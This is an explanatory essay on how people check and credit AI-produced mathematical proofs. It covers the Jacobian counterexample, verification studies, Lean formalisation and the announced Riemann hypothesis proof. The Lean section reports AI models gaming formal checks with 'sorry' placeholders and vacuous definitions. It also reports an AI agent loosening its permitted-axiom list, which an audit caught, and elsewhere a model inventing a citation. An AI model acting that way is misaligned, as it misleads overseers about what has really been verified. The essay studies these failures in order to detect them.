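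The case does not support the complaint about glossed steps. Thomas Bloom calls the original proof "completely valid", and Arul Shankar found it "quite well written up". But Shankar read an edited version. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then refined the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, is about maps that send a list of n complex numbers to another list of n complex numbers, where each new entry is a polynomial in the old ones. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a map is a polynomial built from its derivatives. Near any point where the determinant is nonzero, different points have different images. The conjecture is that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse, so no two points anywhere share an image.

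On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample for n = 3. He had used Claude Fable 5, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports, and he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The announcement on social media gave the map without explaining it. The map sends (x, y, z) to the three values

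(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map has Jacobian determinant −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this in seconds with a computer algebra program, or more slowly by hand.

The check doesn't explain why such a map exists. Two days later, Terence Tao took up this question in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. For a map of degree seven, the determinant could have degree 18, and about 1,300 of its coefficients would have to vanish for it to be constant. The map's three polynomials have only 120 coefficients each, so there are 360 coefficients to adjust, far fewer than the number of conditions. Tao writes that the example looks like "a massive miracle" when presented as a bare formula.

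His explanation begins by multiplying a linear polynomial L = as + bt by a quadratic Q = cs² + dst + et² to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors, any of which could have been L, so three pairs (L, Q) give the same cubic. But if L and Q have no root in common, changing them slightly moves the roots only slightly, and we can still tell which root of the cubic came from L. Multiplication therefore sends nearby pairs to different cubics even though it sends some distant pairs to the same one, as a counterexample must.

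Doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged, so Tao fixes the scale with the condition

a²e − abd + b²c = 1.

The left-hand side, the *resultant* of L and Q, is zero exactly when they share a root, so the same condition also ensures that they have no root in common. He then allows only cubics in which the coefficient of s²t is 1, which means that ad + bc = 1. Each pair has five coefficients that satisfy two conditions, so the pairs form a three-dimensional set. It remains to show that this set is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space.

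If a is not zero, the two conditions determine d and e from a, b and c. If a is zero, they become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b = c = 1 and leave d and e free. For every a, then, two numbers are free. Tao finds polynomial coordinates that cover both cases at once, and in these coordinates multiplication becomes Alpöge's map, up to simple changes of variable. The three points in the announcement are the three ways of splitting one cubic:

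s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2).

In the first, L is t. In the other two, L is s − t/2 and −(s + t/2).

Part of the explanation is still a calculation. The method works only for a special kind of condition on the cubic, such as the one above, and Tao writes that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for this. A glossed step hides this kind of difficulty. Tao wrote out the calculation in full and told readers which part he could verify but not explain.

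AI also helped with the explanation. Tao discloses that he discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. He doesn't say which ideas, if any, came from those conversations, so readers can't tell from the post how much of the explanation is his own.

Others explained the map differently, and their work led to new results. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that Gallagher found an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July and that Speyer gave a geometric account on 23 July, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. Gao replaced the curve with surfaces of higher dimension and obtained counterexamples for every n above 2, some of which send arbitrarily many points to a typical image. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026)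 gives an easier way to find such a map. The original formula alone settled the conjecture for n = 3 and above, since adding unchanged coordinates extends it, while the case n = 2 is still open. But Gao's maps for n = 4 and 5 are genuinely different from these extensions, and he found them by understanding how the original map works.

### Reports from people who use the models

Both of those results attracted leading experts, but most proofs by language models will have one or two readers. The blog post *Even more on AI and math* describes such a case. In 2015 a researcher posed an open problem in theoretical computer science. In 2026 a colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, gave it to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and suggested that it first try to show that the problem is NP-hard, which would mean that a fast algorithm almost certainly does not exist. The model returned a proof after nearly an hour.

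The AI's proof was more than seven pages long. The researcher could not see the intuition behind it or keep all its notation in mind, even though it was in their own field. Both colleagues asked the AI to look for faults, and it found none. The researcher decided it would be easier to prove the result again than to understand the AI's proof. The new proof is two pages long and shows something slightly stronger.

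The AI's proof helped by showing which way the answer would go and giving the researcher a reason to return to the problem. The researcher thinks that proof is probably right but never confirmed it, and the theorem is now secure because of the researcher's own two-page proof. The researcher acknowledges that people find their own proofs easier to remember than other people's, so part of the shorter proof's advantage may be personal.

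Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, describes a more routine kind of supervision in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he does not count their agreement as independent confirmation, because different models tend to make related errors. Like First Proof's referees, he complains that the models spend paragraphs on elementary points and leave the main one "hidden in a turn of phrase".

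Idrissi worries most that a model will slip in an extra assumption, call a construction natural without checking that it is compatible with the rest, or apply a theorem where it does not hold. A model can surround such a mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics, and polished writing makes it harder to notice. For now he is more suspicious of an AI's argument than of one from a colleague whose work he knows. He would change this if reliable evidence showed that a system made fewer mistakes than people, but he would still audit it, since an update or a new subject could change how well it performs.

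### A working procedure

These practices, together with what First Proof's referees found, suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to rely on a model's proof or publish it:

1. Find the claim on which everything else depends. The length of a passage is a poor guide, because the key step may take up one sentence.
2. Ask the model for a complete proof of that claim alone, with no appeal to standard arguments. Other models can attack the answer before a person reads it.
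3. Open each cited source at the cited place, and compare the assumptions and conclusion of the result there with what the proof uses.
4. Search for earlier uses of the *method* as well as earlier proofs of the theorem.
5. Rewrite the proof so that the key idea comes first and routine steps take up little space.

Steps 1 to 3 test correctness, step 4 covers attribution, and step 5 covers exposition. The model's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture mainly needed step 4 and some of step 5.

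Submission 5C illustrates how the steps would work on a flawed proof. In it, ChatGPT tried in June to show that a randomly disturbed, heat-like system has only one long-run equilibrium. Step 1 is easy because the model itself labelled a property called absolute continuity as the key point. The property means that any event with probability zero under the known equilibrium also has probability zero when the system starts from a given state. In step 2, the supervisor would ask for a proof that this holds from every starting state, since the submission supports it only with a citation. Step 3 would show that the cited result covers only almost every starting state.

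Step 4 turns up another problem, a missing citation. The submission proves that an equilibrium exists without mentioning that this equilibrium, a Gibbs measure, was already known, and Abouzaid and colleagues report that it should have cited the earlier work. Step 5 cannot begin until someone supplies the missing argument. ProofCouncil's 5A, an answer to the same problem, supplies one by bounding the effect of the sharp push at zero and deducing absolute continuity after a finite time. A rewritten proof could open with that bound and replace the existence half with a citation. But a supervisor who had only 5C and could not fill the gap would have only a correct proof of a known result.

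### What supervision costs

First Proof includes one estimate of how long a repair takes. A referee of submission 10A, ProofCouncil's answer to the problem on von Neumann algebras, thought the approach correct but the text "not really understandable except to the limited number of experts". The referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and perhaps a week to rewrite it and fix all the issues, on top of the $673 that ProofCouncil's run had cost. The problem's contributor had expected a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student to need two or three weeks to prove the result and write it up from scratch, so the AI's draft might save some time, but repairing it would take an expert rather than a student.

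Other accounts of the human effort are less precise. Re-proving the 2015 problem took the researcher "quite a while" and delayed other work. Wood believes the experts who studied the unit-distance disproof could have found a counterexample themselves in the same amount of time, although without the model they would have had no reason to start looking. Checking that disproof went smoothly partly because the digested version is only a few pages long. Victor Wang, who also worked on it, suspects people would have been less willing to check the details of a longer argument.

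Case reports like these can't show how often supervision succeeds. People write about a proof when it settles a famous problem or when the struggle makes a good story, and they have less reason to report a draft they abandoned after a week. A supervisor who wrongly approves a proof doesn't know there is a failure to report. To measure the success rate, researchers would have to give mathematicians a mixture of sound and flawed proofs, ask some of them to follow a set procedure, and record how long they took and which flaws they missed.

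### What mathematicians now ask of authors

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, dated 2 June 2026, would make most of this work a duty. Under it, authors should disclose the tools and computing resources they used, cite earlier results precisely, and provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate". Because models are known to attribute ideas poorly, authors should actively look for the sources that made a result possible and state in the paper if they can't trace an idea satisfactorily. The declaration also suggests that mathematical organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in AI proofs. More than 2,600 people have signed it, and the working group that wrote it included Johannes Schmitt, one of ProofCouncil's developers.

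In addition to a human-written explanation of the proof, Boldt wants authors to explain why the result matters and how it connects with other problems. He would require a formal proof for every result obtained with a language model, though it wouldn't have to be polished enough to go into mathlib. He also wants authors to publish the exact model version, prompts and harness. He warns that prompting could otherwise become a secret art, much as sixteenth-century mathematicians hid their solution of the cubic equation. OpenAI disclosed none of these details for the unit-distance disproof. For its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, it released the whole two-page prompt but not the model version. The prompt had several agents try different approaches while others looked for flaws in their work.

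On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a letter titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. A week earlier, an AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). Tao (2026), one of the 25, invited others to sign, and more than 7,000 people did within a week. The letter mainly criticises AI companies, whose goals it contrasts with those of mathematicians. It calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and warns that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

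Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who had helped to explain the unit-distance disproof, agrees in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that mathematics faces a crisis, but he thinks the letter treats one mathematical temperament as the right one. Some mathematicians mainly want understanding, and solve problems along the way, while others mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to do so. M. Levent Doğan, in a reply in Proofs and Prompts, accepts the letter's view of mathematics but complains that the letter proposes no change to how the profession rewards its members. Universities and journals have counted papers and results for decades, and he thinks it would be strange to blame machines for producing them efficiently.

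Boldt argues that it is fair to demand explanations, prompts and formal proofs from authors who use language models, even though other mathematicians don't have to supply them. Authors who use the models do substantially less work, he says, so they should carry a higher burden of proof. He adds that the rules would protect referees from a flood of quickly generated papers.

The argument about effort is weaker than the one about referees. It applies to someone who submits the output of a single prompt, but not to someone who spends a week rewriting it. The need to protect referees doesn't depend on how hard the author worked. If an author doesn't spend the two days to a week that a paper like 10A needs, a referee has to, or the paper goes unread. That need supports asking authors to find, check and explain the key step. It gives much less support to asking them to publish their prompts, which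 save a referee little time, so that request has to be justified by Boldt's separate concern about secrecy.

The duty to credit sources may not be specific to AI. Juhász, writing for Proofs and Prompts, argues that failures of attribution are more common among mathematicians than the community likes to admit. Some people take ideas deliberately. Others forget a conversation and later "independently" rediscover what they heard. He compares them to a language model that had the conversation in its training data. He doesn't excuse either, and a rule that authors must search for the origins of their ideas would help in both cases.

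## What step-by-step checking and formal proof can repair

Supervising a model's proof can take an expert days, and software can now do part of that work. Some tools make a model write out every step or compare each cited result with its source, and proof assistants check formal proofs. These tools mainly detect gaps, so they help less with poor exposition and missing credit.

### Writing out every step

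A model that reads a whole proof and gives a verdict may accept a confidently worded sentence without testing it. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, from June 2026, Yifeng Sun instead has the model split the proof into single deductions and rewrite each in finer detail without changing the reasoning. The model also sorts what each step uses into statements from the proof itself, nontrivial outside results, and elementary facts. For each outside result, it must fill in an entry in what Sun calls a theorem ledger, giving the exact statement, a proof or precise source, and an explanation of why the result applies.

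The model marks a step as verified only when everything in it has support. To call a step flawed, it must point to a specific fault, such as a false statement, and then check that the fault is real. All other steps stay open, and five attempts in a row without progress lead to rejection. If the model follows these rules, a step justified "by standard arguments" can't pass until the model supplies those arguments.

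Sun tested the method on 21 answers to First Proof's February questions, running each test three times. A rejection counted only if the model also located a faulty step.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4 reads the whole proof strictly | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4 judges one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
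| Codex 5.4 uses the full method | 8 | 10 |

The full method classified 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, the same as judging one sentence at a time. It caught one more invalid proof but also rejected one more valid one. That is better for someone who wants to rely on a theorem, but a difference of one proof each way is weak evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 correctly when Sun simply asked it to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that Gemini had been trained on First Proof's published material.

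The method rejected some valid proofs over steps that are routine for specialists but gaps for other readers. One family of proofs divides by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which specialists assume are positive, although the stated definition allows them to be zero. An author can use the objection to see which sentence to add. The expanded proofs are less useful to readers because the method also expands the routine steps, and June's referees already had too many of those.

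### Checking a proof in separate pieces

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) divide proofs into self-contained parts, as in formal proofs, but keep ordinary language. A model rewrites a proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks each module separately, assuming the conclusions of the others. A final call to the model combines the reported problems and filters out trivial ones.

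The paper illustrates this with a model's solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. An early result shows that a certain set can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign, which is false for a set such as {1, −2}. In a long proof these statements may be pages apart, but the module places the exact earlier result beside its use. June's submission 5C made a similar error by treating "almost every" as "every".

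Barkallah and colleagues, who include First Proof's Mohammed Abouzaid, also built a test from the June referee reports. They excluded one system whose proofs contained many errors, and kept only answers on which the referees agreed. Of the 16 remaining proofs, three were correct and the other 13 contained 24 errors in total. GPT-5.5 checked the proofs both in modules and as wholes, with access to the web except for First Proof's website.

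*Recall* is the share of the errors the referees found that a checker also finds, and *precision* is the share of the checker's complaints that match one of those errors. In a single run, the modular method found about 16 of the 24 errors (a recall of 0.66), while reading whole proofs found about 13 (0.54). Precision was nearly the same, at 0.77 for the modular method and 0.76 for reading whole proofs. Pooling several runs raised the modular method's recall to 0.71.

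A supervisor therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as approval, and should expect roughly one complaint in four to be unfounded by the referees' standard. The test included only three correct proofs, so it gives little evidence of how often the method would object to a correct one. Another model decided which complaints matched. On 100 human-written papers containing an error that their authors later corrected, GPT-5.4 mini still missed roughly 40 per cent of the known errors after eight runs.

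Asking several different models to check a proof is also less reassuring than it might seem, because they can make the same mistakes. For *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote each step of a proof both in prose and in Lean, and the prose step was labelled according to whether the formal step passed Lean's check. Four commercial models then judged 200 of these proofs. Each labelled every step correctly in between 72 and 80 per cent of the proofs, but all four got the same 26 proofs wrong. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect less than one such proof. Some of the Lean-based labels for those 26 proofs may be wrong, since a formal step can fail when the prose is sound. In a blind audit of an earlier version of the data, another model found nothing wrong with 13 of 30 steps labelled as unjustified assumptions.

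### Checking whether a source contains the claim

Both methods for checking prose proofs also cover citations. Sun's ledger requires a source for a cited result and a reason why it applies, and Barkallah and colleagues tell their checker to test whether the proof uses every cited result correctly. Neither study reports how often its citation checks succeed, and Sun warns that a model may oversimplify a theorem it finds online.

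*KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, uses Lean to narrow down which outside results need checking. It lists the outside results that a proof depends on as explicit conditions, and a program traces which of them the final theorem uses. For June's submission 4C, the list would have included the theorem that ChatGPT invented and credited to Guth. Lean would then confirm that the answer follows *if* that theorem holds, but someone would still have to check Guth's paper for it.

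### What Lean leaves to people

In a complete formal proof, Lean's *kernel*, a small program that checks each inference, leaves no room for a glossed step. The counting proof about dominoes in the first section would fail at "by a standard parity argument". But someone could still get a file past Lean without the argument:

| How to avoid the parity argument | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Write "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof | Lean's list of the axioms used |
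| Declare the claim as a new axiom | The same list |
| Make the claim a hypothesis of the theorem | Reading the theorem's statement |
| Define "tiling" so that no board has one | Reading the definition |

Some models take such shortcuts. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs, all from one model on one benchmark, because they relied on the placeholder. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) checked every compiled proof by three models and found no placeholder in the proofs from two of them. Lean can list a proof's axioms with a single command, so this fault is easy to catch.

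Shortcuts in definitions and hypotheses are harder to catch because the axiom list doesn't show them. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a project in which 34 of 71 tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. In _Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE_ (2026), the developers turned an unproved claim into an explicit hypothesis that only other checks and a mathematical review could catch. An AI agent in the same project once loosened the list of permitted axioms, and an audit found the change 14 minutes later.

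A formal statement can also differ from the intended one by accident. Kevin Buzzard, who writes the blog Xena, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A natural first attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This slip does little harm because nobody can prove a false statement, but a statement that is too easy to prove is worse. In a project on kinetic theory, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira, Lean accepted a theorem that held only because a class of functions in it contained nothing but the zero function. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports 398 mechanically certified defects in five widely used Lean benchmarks, including theorems that hold only vacuously.

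Comparing statements is usually much less work than reading a proof, but not always. Buzzard estimates that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He also found that for about 38 of the 290 papers that came with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees a Lean file beside a paper might easily assume so.

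The kernel can also be faulty. Buzzard mentions a recent soundness bug in Lean, the kind of bug that could let it accept a false proof. The usual defence is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on 20 November 2026, is the most extreme case so far of a result that is certain but barely explained. Maier (2026) stresses in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there is no paper. Alpöge's four-page note announces the result and explains why he released only code. Pagel reports that Alpöge estimates a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages.

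Alpöge's code proves the Riemann hypothesis as mathlib states it, that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the code proves exactly this statement in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the announcement. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had compared the statements, and several checkers had accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the code's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

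*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) describes another rebuild, which took 52 hours, and traces what the theorem depends on. A condition that is always true could make the theorem weaker than it seems if it appears in the theorem's statement. In the middle of the proof, such a condition may be useless, but it can't make the conclusion false, because the kernel has checked every inference.

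None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the code, divides the argument into three parts:

1. Number theory gives an upper bound for certain combinations of sums over primes, measured from their expected size. For every small ε > 0, the combination is at most x^(1/2 + 9ε) throughout ranges from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as desired.
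2. The Mellin transform, which also appears in OpenAI's sphere-packing proof, shows that a zero with real part above 1/2 would conflict with this bound.
3. If s is a nontrivial zero, so is 1 − s. A zero to the left of the line would therefore have a partner to the right, so every nontrivial zero lies on it.

The atlas describes the second and third parts as well understood and places the difficulty in the first, which uses chains of about √x "theta lifts" and bounds from Iwasawa theory. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with several AI models, stops at a similar place. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further claims, none of which it proves outright. The readable accounts thus explain the easier parts most fully, as many of June's submissions did. Unlike those submissions, they mark what is missing, and Lean has checked the missing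 parts.

The code was also hard to read. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, notes that only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained comments. The final argument needed only 6.6 per cent of the code, and the rest built the tools for it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released two rewritten versions. One is compact, with about 76,000 lines, which Jay estimates is equivalent to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The other is meant for readers and has about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many, plus documentation and guides.

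A formal proof can be very long and still have a readable counterpart. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines but follows a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, so anyone who wants the ideas can read the exposition instead. For the Riemann hypothesis, people have to extract the ideas from the code.

### Whether a proof must be intelligible

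In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can understand and share. A proof differs from other evidence, they write, because it gives readers a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since they can in principle check it alone. Someone who can't follow the argument has to trust the person or program that checked it. No human has read the 17 million lines of code, so in their view it lacks what sets proofs apart from other evidence.

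De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians in practice trust each other outside their own fields. The best reply starts from this concession. A mathematician who cites a theorem from a distant field already relies on other people's reading. Someone who runs a checker relies instead on a small program that anyone can inspect, and can repeat the check with a program by a different author. A person could also follow any single inference in the code, though there are far too many to follow them all.

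Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, takes a view that supports this reply in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), published six weeks before the Riemann announcement. He cares about the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

The reply deals with trust better than with understanding. Mathematicians have spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop that condition without knowing how the proof works. They can't yet apply its method to another problem. De Toffoli and Duede are right that the code lacks something important, but what it lacks is exposition. Refusing to call the code a proof would hide that its correctness is settled.

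### Why checking does not restore credit

Formal proof may even make missing credit more common. In a prose proof, one reference often both supports a claim and credits its author. A complete formal proof derives everything from its axioms, so it needs no supporting citations. An author who cites only for support then has no reason to cite anyone. If the lower bound in June's submission 2A were correctly formalised, Lean would accept the proof whether or not it mentioned Schwartz.

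Separate tools try to judge whether a result is new, and Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise several tests of them from 2026. In one, 18 models compared a paper with a possible earlier source and rated the novelty of its task, problem and method separately. They often reached the right verdict without good evidence, and they were weakest at judging methods. In another test, a screening tool for mathematics found nothing when the earlier source was outside the collections it searched. Submission 2A applied a known method to a new problem, which is the kind of case the 18 models handled worst, even when given the right paper for comparison.

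The Riemann proof will need a long list of credits. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (*Quanta Magazine*, cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Rubinstein's draft now lists the published results that the code uses. Lean accepted the proof without that list, but readers need it to learn whose work Alpöge and Claude built on.
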